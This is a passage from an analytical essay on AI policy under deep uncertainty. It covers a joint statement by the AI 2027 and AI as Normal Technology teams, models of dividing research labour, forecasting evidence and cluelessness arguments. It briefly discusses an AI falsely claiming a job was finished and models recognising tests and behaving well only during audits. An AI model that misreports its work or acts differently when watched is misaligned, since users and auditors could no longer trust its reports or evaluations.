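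Stix and Maas support the proposal with two historical cases. In 2003 the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley quarrelled in public, and the field came to look hopelessly divided. By contrast, the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. The second case doesn't fit the proposal very well, because the scientists agreed on a reason as well as a policy. They shared a theory of nuclear deterrence, which they taught to officials.

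Stix and Maas see risks in their own proposal. If two groups agree on policy X early, they may stop talking, even though further discussion would have led both to prefer policy Y. An agreement may also break down as AI changes, because nobody has worked out the conditions under which it holds.

### The joint statement

The most thorough test so far involves the two teams whose frameworks the researcher is weighing. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted a two-day workshop. Sayash Kapoor attended, along with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher. The participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought in Arvind Narayanan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, and drafted a statement that all of them revised. Asterisk published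 it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The statement has eleven points. The first five are forecasts. Several of them use the term "strong AGI", which means AI systems that can do virtually everything at least as well as the best humans, including learning new tasks and working on their own. The table combines the first two forecasts.

| What both teams expect | What the *AI 2027* team adds | What Narayanan and Kapoor add |
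|---|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, but strong AGI within ten years would not be normal | Strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten years | Strong AGI needs feedback from the real world, which limits the pace. If it came that soon, their framework would have failed |
| AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | Some benchmarks show how close AI is to automating AI research | Benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, and people will outdo AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
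| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, and AI may still fail at simple tasks then | The three members' median dates for strong AGI are 2030, 2033 and 2035 | The remaining flaws will probably take much longer than ten years to fix |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | A more important technology than any before it will follow very quickly | Slow adoption will limit AI's effects, as it did with earlier inventions |

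The third forecast is about a specific kind of mistake. A travel agent may book an inconvenient flight to Paris but won't send the customer to London by mistake. Neither team would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI system still made mistakes like booking the London flight and then lied about having finished the job.

The other six points concern policy. Both teams think alignment, or training AI systems to act on people's values, is unsolved, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They want governments and companies to fund alignment research but not to rely on it as the last line of defence. They also oppose giving today's AI autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. The *AI 2027* team adds that handing over important decisions to AI may eventually make sense, if somebody has first rigorously shown that the systems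 are safe.

Three of the points are about information. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, let independent auditors test models during and after training, and publish their reasons for thinking a system is safe. Whistleblowers and outside researchers should have better legal protection. Governments should hire enough experts to follow the technology and evaluate models that matter for national security, and should watch for rapid progress that developers keep secret. The *AI 2027* team expects such progress once AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other bottlenecks to prevent it. Both think such progress would be dangerous and that openness is useful either way.

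Finally, both teams think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, because people benefit from the products, learn about the risks and can use AI to defend themselves.

### Where the agreement stops

The workshop participants had been looking for disagreement, so they can't easily be accused of having chosen only the points on which they agreed. They also limited themselves to the next few years, though, and the *AI 2027* team expects the two stories to diverge mainly after that. The most expensive decisions depend on the later years:

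- The statement is silent on halting the training of the most capable models. Kokotajlo's later plan would have governments hold superintelligence back for a decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions of this kind.
- It is also silent on open weights, the subject of half the researcher's bill, and on licences for training, the subject of the other half.
- The teams split on how far to rely on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can manage AI's effects. The *AI 2027* team expects those controls to fail against superhuman systems, so for strong AGI it considers alignment essential.

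This last split would matter as soon as a government had money to spend. Both teams would support a budget for AI safety, but one would put much more of it into alignment research and the other into access limits and audits. The statement also offers the committee no guidance on whether to prevent AGI altogether, a debate that CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, describes as larger and potentially more consequential than current ones.

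The agreement also covers only two of the three frameworks. Kulveit and colleagues could reasonably object that spreading AI through the economy is how people would lose their influence. So a measure that both teams support can be bad under a framework that neither represents.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement between people with opposed views can be evidence that a claim is true. The ecologist Richard Levins explained when this is so in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). No model of an ecosystem can be general, realistic and precise at once, so every model simplifies something. Levins recommended building several models that simplify in different ways. If they all give the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

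Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that models of the same thing usually aren't independent, because they share assumptions, and that their agreement may only reflect a shared mistake.

A calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose each team gets 80% of its yes-or-no forecasts right, and the researcher starts with no opinion about a particular one. If the teams' errors are independent and both say yes, the odds that they are right are

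(0.8 × 0.8) : (0.2 × 0.2) = 16 : 1,

a probability of 94%. If both teams simply repeat the same source, the second adds nothing, and the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. If the second team copies the first half the time and otherwise judges independently, the odds are

0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) : 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 6 : 1,

or about 86%.

The two teams' errors may be correlated despite their many disagreements, because they had studied the same AI systems and benchmarks and then spent months discussing the future with one another. Their agreement that strong AGI would "probably" not arrive before 2029 was also loose, and the *AI 2027* team said it only barely agreed. Someone who gives early strong AGI a 40% chance and someone who gives it 1% can both say "probably not". If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, the threshold for acting is 10%, so the first person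 should act and the second should not.

### A forecast that failed

Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The next month AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Hardly anyone who read the forecast in 2025 would have taken it to allow for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later, though someone could still defend it by saying that mathematics isn't a science or that people had chosen the problems.

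The most likely explanation is that the teams shared an assumption. The main reason they give for doubting AI's abilities in 2029 is that rare errors are hard to eliminate. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will book flights reliably, but it matters much less in mathematics, where a computer can check proofs and discard the bad ones. A success rate that would be useless for booking flights can therefore be enough in mathematics. If an AI system produces a valid proof in only 1% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

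The failure doesn't show which framework is right, because both teams made the forecast and each could explain the result afterwards. The *AI 2027* team could say that capabilities arrived sooner than even they expected. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that mathematics doesn't require laboratories, customers or regulators, so the bottlenecks they describe hardly apply to it. The other part of the forecast, that people would still do most of the world's work, was holding at the end of 2026.

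Most of the policies never depended on the forecast, so they may still be right even if the forecast was wrong. Audits and disclosure are useful whether AI discovers new science in 2026 or 2040. A system that proves theorems may still lie about a booking, so the case against letting it run a power grid is as strong as before. Watching for secret progress has become more urgent, because a system that can solve famous math problems may also be able to solve some problems in AI research.

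General support for spreading AI through the economy is the policy that most needs another look. Both teams based it partly on the idea that AI would remain an ordinary tool for some years. The policy may still be right, because hospitals and power companies need good tools to defend themselves, but a system that can find new results can also find new ways to attack.

The failed forecast also affects when a government should act. The statement sets no deadline for its policies, so a government that expected little to change before 2029 could take three years to hire its experts. Under the timing rule for triggers, it should now start sooner, even if it still wants the same measures.

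People can also agree on a policy because they share a mistake. Both teams want independent auditors to test models, though they also say that AI systems are often misaligned in ways that tests don't detect. If models can recognise a test and behave well during it, audits will be less useful than both teams assume. The researcher should therefore ask for evidence that audits work rather than rely on the teams' agreement.

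### A consensus of the whole field

Six people can't speak for AI research as a whole. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that nobody has yet set up a good process for finding out what the field agrees on. Many researchers produce evidence, and the *International AI Safety Report* gathers it, but the step from evidence to general agreement among experts is missing. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, to organise this process. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2024, and policymakers already respect it.

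The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has published six major reports since 1988. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a panel chooses among them to balance regions, institutions and disciplines. The experts meet repeatedly and try to persuade one another instead of voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the remaining uncertainty in standard terms tied to ranges of probability. The reports can also include rival interpretations and comments from dissenters.

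Bommasani's idea of consensus is stricter than Sunstein's because it requires experts to agree on the basis of accumulated evidence. This process could be very useful on narrower questions, such as whether a particular safeguard resists attack. It is less suited to the dispute between the frameworks, which is largely about how firms, armies and voters will respond to AI. Machine learning researchers have no special knowledge of that. Bommasani also acknowledges that the AI industry, which has a stake in the answers, provides much of the conference's funding and many of its participants.

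Bommasani worries that several parallel efforts would fragment the field and make consensus harder to reach. Levins's argument favors parallel efforts, because 10,000 researchers trained on the same papers may share a mistake even if they agree after a long discussion. Two panels that reached the same conclusion without reading each other's drafts would provide better evidence. A good compromise might be to have separate groups record their judgements before they meet. Published dissents would be valuable in either case, because a policymaker can see from them which assumptions the majority has made.

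### Is common ground only cheap and vague?

Predd, Baker and colleagues at RAND (2026) have looked for common ground on national strategy. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, they argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with AI systems that leaves people in meaningful control of their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to develop one. Yuan (2026), who introduced a Chinese version of the paper at Fudan University, highlights its claim that Washington and Beijing, though rivals, both want to keep the ability to decide their own future.

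That is an agreement on a general principle, and it settles very little. An American official could think that America winning the race to AGI is the only way to preserve self-determination, and a Chinese official could think the same about China winning. Both could accept the principle and still race each other.

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) starts from six model strategies and ends with several "no-regret" steps that could form the foundation of a comprehensive strategy. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* describes no-regret steps as investments that benefit society whether or not a new risk materialises. Critics object that this approach favours cheap or vague measures, because almost nobody opposes cheap ones and everybody can interpret vague ones as they like.

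The objection about cost has a lot of truth in it, as a formula from national security planning shows. FAS's *Converging Risks*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, sets two pictures of AI side by side. In one, AI is a powerful technology spreading through fallible institutions, and in the other, it is on a path towards systems that people may be unable to control. FAS analyses risk as

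risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Take some invented numbers. In the first picture, a serious threat has a 50% chance of appearing and does 10 units of harm if it succeeds. In the second, it has a 10% chance of appearing and does 1,000. In both, it succeeds 40% of the time. The risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2 in the first picture and 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 in the second. The researcher now compares two measures:

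| Measure | Cost | Net benefit in the first picture | Net benefit in the second picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the vulnerability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19.5 |
| Remove the vulnerability | 5 | −3 | 35 |

People on both sides agree that vulnerability is bad and support the cheaper measure. They disagree about the more expensive one, which would do much more good if the second picture is right. The cheaper measure is a "no-regret" step in RAND's sense, but its regret in the decision theorist's sense can be large. If the second picture is right, a government that adopted only the cheaper measure would do 15.5 units worse than it could have.

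Some of the agreed measures are expensive or politically very difficult, however. Keeping AI out of critical systems costs a power company little while AI is unreliable, but it will cost more and more as AI improves and competitors start using it. CFG, a think tank in Brussels, proposes policies for Europe that are meant to work however AI develops. They include research to make AI models harder to misuse and a unified European capital market, which governments have discussed for years without completing.

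Vagueness is easier to avoid, and Stix and Maas consider it the worst outcome for an agreement of this kind. If two groups agree that companies should develop AI responsibly, they stop arguing without having produced a rule. Stix and Maas would have them agree on something like a certification scheme with named tests. The joint statement partly meets that standard. Its demand for audits during and at the end of training is fairly specific, but its call for more government expertise has no budget or date.

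The researcher can also look for packages of policies. In the numerical example, removing the vulnerability scores −3 in the first picture and 35 in the second. Suppose she adds public money to help hospitals and small firms adopt AI, which scores 10 in the first picture and −5 in the second, where new users bring new dangers. The package scores 7 and 30, so both camps prefer it to nothing, though each dislikes half of it. She doesn't need to compare lives with freedom to see this, because each camp adds up only its own scores. But she would have to put both parts into one law and make them hard to separate, since each camp would do better by repealing the half it dislikes.

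## Should each researcher hold several frameworks, or only the field as a whole?

Two camps can produce a package like that without anyone holding both frameworks, because each camp can write one half. This suggests a reply to the critics that concedes much of their complaint. Each researcher could commit to one framework and develop it as well as she can, while the field as a whole pursues several. She would never have to reason from contradictory premises, and she would always know what to advise.

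### Ten researchers and two methods

The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave this idea its standard model in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess and build models, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work. If every chemist chooses X-rays, and X-rays don't work on this molecule, nobody finds the structure.

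In the model, each method has a ceiling p, its chance of success with unlimited workers. In one of Kitcher's versions, a method that n people use succeeds with probability

p × (1 − e^(−kn)),

where k sets how quickly the method responds to effort. Each extra worker adds less than the one before. Suppose there are ten researchers, the ceilings are 0.6 and 0.3, k is 0.3, and at most one of the methods can work.

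| Researchers on the better method | Researchers on the other method | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 57% |
| 8 | 2 | 68% |
| 6 | 4 | 71% |
| 5 | 5 | 70% |

The best split of ten people puts four on a method with half the prospects of the other, because the tenth person on the better method adds only about 1 percentage point, while the first person on the weaker one adds almost 8.

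Kitcher argues that ambition could lead a researcher to volunteer as one of the four on the worse method. Suppose there is a prize for the discovery, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. If all ten use the better method, each has a 5.7% chance of the prize. Someone who leaves to work alone on the other method has a 7.8% chance. A second person also gains by leaving, but a third doesn't, so the group settles at eight and two. Ten researchers who pursue the prize therefore have a 68% chance of making the discovery, compared with 57% for ten who disregard the prize and all pick the better method.

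Michael Strevens developed the point about credit in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Science gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Strevens explains this rule as a way of allocating researchers among projects to society's benefit. Muldoon and Weisberg explain in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011) that he also considers a scheme that rewards researchers according to how much each adds to their project's chances. In the example above, that scheme would keep the group at the best split, six and four.

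Researchers who come second get more credit than the priority rule suggests. Kellogg Insight (2025) describes a study of more than 1,600 races to publish the structure of a protein. Papers that came second received 21% fewer citations over five years, but they were only 2.6% less likely to be published. Credit for second place weakens the incentive to leave a crowded project. In the extreme case, where everyone on the successful method gets full credit, all ten researchers would go back to the better method.

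The model also assumes that everybody knows what everybody else is working on. Muldoon and Weisberg dropped this assumption in a simulation with 500 scientists and two equally valuable projects, one of which needed more people. When the scientists could see the whole field, they divided themselves well between the projects. As their view narrowed, more of them chose the easier project, and below a certain range nobody worked on the harder one.

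Two further assumptions matter more for AI. Kitcher's chemists can recognise a correct answer when they have one. A safety method that works on today's AI systems may fail on later ones, so a field could divide its labour well and still not know which group had succeeded. Kitcher also found that splitting up loses its advantage when acting at once is valuable enough. Suppose theory T has a probability of 0.6 and its rival 0.4. If everyone backs T, the field gains 100 when T is true and loses 100 when it is false, an average gain of 20. If the field splits, it has an 80% chance of settling the dispute, which is worth 50, so the average gain is 40 and splitting is better. But if backing T immediately would gain or lose 250 instead of 100, its average gain is 50 and splitting is worse.

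A more basic difficulty is that collective pluralism may depend on individual pluralism. Kitcher points out that a person who cares only about reaching the truth herself has no reason to pursue the less likely theory. Doing so makes sense only when she considers what her colleagues are doing and what the group needs. A researcher who joins the four for that reason has already compared both methods and taken both seriously. The field can do without such researchers only if vanity, stubbornness or a funder's money leads someone else to work on the less likely theory.

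### How much should researchers tell one another?

Even a well-divided field can lose its diversity too early, because researchers hear about one another's results and change their minds. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives an example with four medical researchers. A new treatment is better than the old one, but they don't know this. They put the chance that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 respectively, so only the last two try it. By chance, both get mildly discouraging results, each 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better.

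If the researchers share their results, even the most optimistic one drops from 0.66 to 0.46. All four then go back to the old treatment for good, because using it gives them no new evidence about the new one. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would have dropped only to about 0.56 and tried the new treatment again. With these numbers, the chance of two bad results in a row is 16%.

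Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, every researcher saw everyone's results, while in others the researchers formed a ring and each saw only their two neighbours' results. The rings settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer.

People who work on these models often cite stomach ulcers as a real example of this. In 1954 an influential study reported that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and doctors blamed acid for decades before Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that bacteria were responsible. The usual explanation is that too many people had heard of the 1954 study. Later historical research suggests that the field had already given up on bacteria before the study appeared, which would make ulcers a poor example.

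The simulated result is also sensitive to the model's settings. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tests the model with other values. In Zollman's original, the better option succeeds 50.1% of the time and the worse one 50%. With ten researchers who each run 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage falls below 2 percentage points when the better option succeeds 51% of the time, and disappears at 52.5%. The ring also has little advantage in large groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better option and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average and the fully connected group needed 20. If a round took a month, that would be about 165 years instead of less than two.

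Restricting communication therefore helps when evidence is scarce and the options are hard to tell apart, which is often true of questions about AI risk. But researchers who think AI may soon improve itself don't have time for the delay, so they have less reason to accept Zollman's advice than those who expect AI to spread slowly.

A related model offers a way to avoid the delay. In Zollman's simulations, each researcher always uses whichever option she currently thinks best. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman later let researchers sometimes try the option that looked worse. The ring still did better when they did this rarely, but the fully connected group did better when they did it often. Rosenstock and colleagues found both patterns again, at exploration rates of 5% and 35%, though both faded as the better option became easier to spot. The best argument from these models for individual pluralism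 is that a community whose members each explore more than one option doesn't need to keep them ignorant of each other's work.

People can also alternate between working alone and comparing notes. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which groups tried to solve a problem over several rounds. People who saw each other's answers in every round explored too little and found the best solution less often, although their average solution was good. Groups that saw each other's answers only every third round explored independently and could still copy a good solution when somebody found one.

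### Four levels of pluralism

"Hold several frameworks" is vague advice because research can vary in several respects. Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes four levels. Of the AI examples here, only the one about language models and brains is his.

- **Methods.** Archaeologists reconstructed a fifth-century sacrifice at the Maya city of Tikal from burnt bones, isotopes, missionaries' reports and surviving images. An AI researcher might similarly combine experiments, proofs and history.
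- **Approaches to the same problem.** To find out whether a model deceives its users, one team could examine its internal workings while another tests its behaviour.
- **Ways of making the problem concrete.** Some people assume that dangerous AI will be a larger version of today's language models, others that it will work more like a brain. Nineteenth-century chemists similarly disagreed about whether to define atoms by weight, by volume or by what could replace what in a compound.
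- **Problems.** One group studies how to control a superhuman system, and another studies how to protect hospitals from hackers.

Shimi thinks that variety in methods is useful when clues are scattered, as they are at Tikal. Einstein, who had a few powerful principles to work from, needed less of it. Shimi expects the greatest benefits at the second and third levels. Even there, variety isn't always necessary. Linguists have reconstructed much of the ancestor of the Indo-European languages with essentially one way of framing the question.

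His warning is about the fourth level. If a field covers several problems, people will drift towards the easier ones and publish good papers while the hard one remains unsolved. That may be fine if the aim is to increase knowledge in general, but it is disastrous if the hard problem is the one that kills people.

The warning is sound, but following it requires knowing which problem is the real one, and the answer depends on the framework. Shimi has in mind alignment researchers who avoid the difficulties of superhuman AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that alignment research is the comfortable option for computer scientists, and that the hard part is getting thousands of badly run organisations to defend themselves. Kulveit and colleagues could call both of these comfortable options. A funder who takes all three views seriously can't choose one problem without choosing a framework, but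 she can keep separate budgets and refuse to count a success on hospital security as progress on alignment.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) also offers direct evidence about whether individuals think better with several ideas. Its author, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. Using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms, he divided them into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand schemes. The foxes' probabilities matched outcomes more closely. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialities, where they knew enough to explain away awkward facts.

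Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and their colleagues later found something similar in a larger project, analysing more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people had made about 199 world events. The best forecasters were more open-minded, but they also knew more about politics and scored higher on intelligence tests, and intelligence predicted accuracy more strongly than open-mindedness did. These are correlations, so they don't show that a hedgehog would improve by adopting a second framework. An experiment in the same project comes closer to testing this. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' accuracy by 6% to 11%. The training covered several techniques, including averaging different estimates, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from considering more views.

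When Tetlock asked experts to work through many detailed scenarios, they found each one more plausible, until their probabilities added up to more than 100%. Foxes, who draw on several frameworks, were more prone to this than hedgehogs, who rely on one. A researcher who reads *AI 2027* and then an essay on slow diffusion may similarly give both outcomes too much probability. She should check that her probabilities for incompatible outcomes do not add up to more than 100%.

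Most of these forecasts concerned elections, wars and economies over a few years. Nobody has tested how well foxes and hedgehogs predict whether a new kind of technology will escape human control. The evidence is good enough to prefer a fox for short-range questions, but suggestive at best for long-range ones.

### Waiting for a fact that changes nothing

Good forecasters may still be slow to act. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992) asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii, or pay $5 to keep the offer open for two days.

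| What the students knew | Bought the holiday | Paid $5 to wait | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| They had passed | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| They had failed | 57% | 31% | 12% |
| They would get the result in two days | 32% | 61% | 7% |

Waiting makes sense for a student who would want the holiday only if she passed. So Tversky and Shafir asked another group what they would do if they passed and if they failed, and only a third gave different answers. Many of the 61% were apparently paying for information that wouldn't change their decision. Tversky and Shafir argue that students who pass have a reason to go (to celebrate) and students who fail have another (to recover), but students who don't know their result have no definite reason.

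In a second problem, people could play a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and then play again. Of those who knew they had won the first round, 69% played again, as did 59% of those who knew they had lost. Only 36% did so when they didn't know the outcome. Anton Kühberger and colleagues failed to reproduce this result in 2001. Ignazio Ziano and colleagues repeated both problems with 890 people in 2021 and found the effect for the holiday problem but not for the gamble. So people do seem to postpone decisions in this way, but not in every kind of choice.

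The holiday resembles an incompletely theorised agreement within one person. Both of the researcher's frameworks may support independent audits of AI companies, one because audits could reveal a dangerous model and the other because they could reveal a badly run company. A colleague committed to either framework has a clear reason to support audits today, but the pluralist may feel that she should first work out which reason is right. There is therefore some truth in the charge that pluralists can't commit. She can guard against this delay by asking what she would do if the first framework were true, and then if the second were. If the answer is the same both times, and waiting has a drawback, she should act now.

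### How divided is AI safety?

Collective pluralism also requires somebody to bring the separate results together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked for collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, roughly the future-harms and present-harms groups that Stix and Maas wanted to bring together. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them and their authors by keyword, and mapped co-authorship. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within a group.

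The field is probably less divided than that figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of authors with at least two papers as mixed because they had keywords from both sides. The share of collaborations that stay within a group is 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. The overall figure is higher than both, so it must depend on how the calculation treats mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities. The figure was still 52.9% after the labels were shuffled at random, so most of that concentration is unrelated to the division between safety and ethics. A more robust result is that only 16.9% of pairs with one author from each side can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. Co-authorship is also a demanding measure, since people can read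 work by researchers they would never write with.

Roytburg and Miller argue that each community gives policymakers an incomplete picture, and they recommend shared benchmarks and joint conference sessions. According to Zollman's model, closer contact might make one side abandon a good idea too soon. That danger is small here, because the two communities mostly study different harms, and a bad result about bias is no evidence against a theory of deception. Shared benchmarks are riskier than joint sessions, because if everyone has to do well on the same test, they may all start working on whatever it measures.

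Funders can keep a field diverse more directly than conferences can. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, described a policy called worldview diversification. A worldview is a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, such as helping the poorest people alive or protecting future generations. The funder gives substantial money to the causes favoured by each worldview it finds plausible, partly because the first grants in an area usually do more good than later ones.

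Suppose a funder has $100 million and two worldviews with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each grant does good only if the worldview it is made under is true, and the good done under each worldview grows with the square root of the money it gets. The best division is about $69 million to $31 million. But if one unit of good under the second worldview is worth 100 units under the first, the same calculation gives the first only about $22,000. A funder who wants to support both has to set the shares by judgement, or by a simulated bargain between the worldviews, as in a moral parliament.

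Worldviews of this kind also differ mostly in values. A funder could split its money among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and still spend all its AI money on projects that assume rapid self-improvement. To hedge between frameworks about AI, it would have to divide that money as well.

### One decision for everybody

Collective pluralism is difficult when one decision binds everyone. A funder can give 69% of its money to one idea and 31% to another, and ten researchers can split six and four, but a legislature can't divide a ban on publishing model weights in the same way.

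The three policies in the earlier table are the halt (80 points if AI advances explosively, 20 if it spreads slowly), monitoring (65 and 70) and light rules (0 and 90). A legislature of 100 members might have 55 who are certain that AI will spread slowly and 45 who are certain that it will advance explosively. Light rules would beat each of the other policies by 55 votes to 45. But if those shares were the probabilities of the two outcomes, light rules would average 49.5 points and monitoring 67.75. The legislature contains both frameworks but votes as if it had only one, because monitoring is no member's first choice. The members could agree on monitoring through bargaining, but the majority can pass light rules without the other members' votes.

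Someone has to combine the frameworks, such as the committee's chair, its staff or a chief scientific adviser. That person has to be able to reason from each framework and compare the results, but doesn't have to believe more than one. Most researchers don't need this skill for their own work. Tetlock's results suggest giving the job of combining frameworks to a "fox", someone who draws on many ideas rather than one big theory.

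She can gain even from hedgehogs by averaging their forecasts. Suppose one expert gives an event a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.3, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.49, an average of 0.25. The average of their forecasts is 0.6, which has a squared error of 0.16. The squared error of an average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, and the gap grows as the experts disagree more. So committed experts can be very useful to a committee, provided somebody averages their forecasts and knows that they are committed.

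An adviser who argues from a single framework without saying so practises what the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., in *The Honest Broker* (2007), calls stealth advocacy, promoting one policy while appearing only to report the science. This does particular harm in a field that divides its labour well, because listeners can mistake the division of labour for the researchers' beliefs. In Kitcher's example, four researchers in ten work on a method that all ten consider half as promising as the other. If each of the ten testified that her own method was the right one, a committee would count six against four and think the two methods were almost equally promising.

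An adviser may argue from one framework openly, as a lawyer argues for a client, if the committee also hears from the other side. The researcher could write the strongest case for the bill assuming rapid self-improvement, say that she is doing so, and add that she gives the assumption a probability of 0.2. Including that probability may well reduce her influence, but without it the committee will mistake her premise for her opinion. If three more advisers argue from the same assumption and also leave out how likely they think it is, the committee will wrongly conclude that they all believe it.

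## When does uncertainty leave no reason to prefer any action?

Even if an adviser states her probabilities openly, they cover only the consequences she has thought of. The licensing bill would also have effects that nobody has imagined, some of them centuries from now. If those effects matter far more than the ones she can foresee, she may have no idea whether the bill would do more good than harm. Philosophers call this cluelessness, and it is the starting point for the strongest argument that deep uncertainty stops people from acting for good reasons.

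James Lenman raised the problem in 2000 as an objection to judging actions by their consequences. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, illustrates it with the story of Johann Kühberger, who said that as a boy he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, an act that any bystander would have praised led to the deaths of millions, as did every trivial event that put Kühberger at the river that day.

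### Simple and complex cluelessness

In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves pointed out that some ignorance of this kind is harmless. Helping a stranger across the road holds up traffic for a few seconds, which changes when some drivers get home, perhaps which children they conceive, and after some generations who is alive. One of those people could be a tyrant, but a tyrant is just as likely to be born if the stranger crosses alone. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and it gives nobody a reason not to help.

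In complex cluelessness, people have some reasons to think one action's unforeseen effects will tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves's example is giving money for bed nets that protect children from malaria. If fewer children die, the population may grow. But parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer children, and researchers disagree about whether the fall in births fully offsets the lives saved. They also disagree about whether growth would be good, since a larger population produces more inventions but also puts more strain on the environment. Unlike the two stories about the tyrant, these considerations don't mirror one another.

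### Two charities

Mogensen uses the bed nets to show how widely complex cluelessness might apply. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children at about $7,500 each. The choice looks easy because, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell's 2018 estimates, $7,500 spent on nets does as much good as preventing the deaths of two to ten young children.

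But Nick Bostrom has calculated that cutting the risk of human extinction by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, because so many people could live in the future. At that rate, ten lives are worth a change in the risk of one in a quadrillion. If the nets raise the risk by that much, through their effects on population, technology or the environment, the harm cancels the good they do now, and if they lower it by that much, they do twice as much good. Nobody can estimate the effect of bed nets on extinction risk that precisely.

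Mogensen concludes that a reasonable person's beliefs about the two charities are a set of probability assignments, some of which favour the charity that provides nets and some the one that provides treats. The maximality rule lets her prefer one charity only if it does better on every assignment, and neither does. Mogensen expects the same result for most other charities, including those that try to reduce the danger from AI.

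He can't prove that the set must include a probability assignment that favours the treats, so he relies on the intuition that our evidence is poor enough to allow one. He also argues only that nobody can rule out maximality as a decision rule. Someone who would still give to the malaria charity has to reject one of these two claims.

### The unawareness argument

Mogensen's donor at least knows which outcomes she is uncertain about. In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni published a series of essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can, about outcomes that nobody has thought of or that people conceive only coarsely. The argument is about impartial reasons, which give weight to everyone an action affects, however far away or far in the future they live. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates it in three premises:

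1. To be justified in preferring action A to action B on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to "expect" that an ideal version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences of both, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no reason to expect that this ideal self would rank A above B, below B or level with it.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

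It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds.

A rule of thumb such as "prevent disasters" doesn't meet the first premise's standard without some reason to think that following the rule leads to better results overall. "Expect" is in quotation marks because DiGiovanni doesn't require a calculation. A rough weighing of the possibilities would do, if a person could carry it out.

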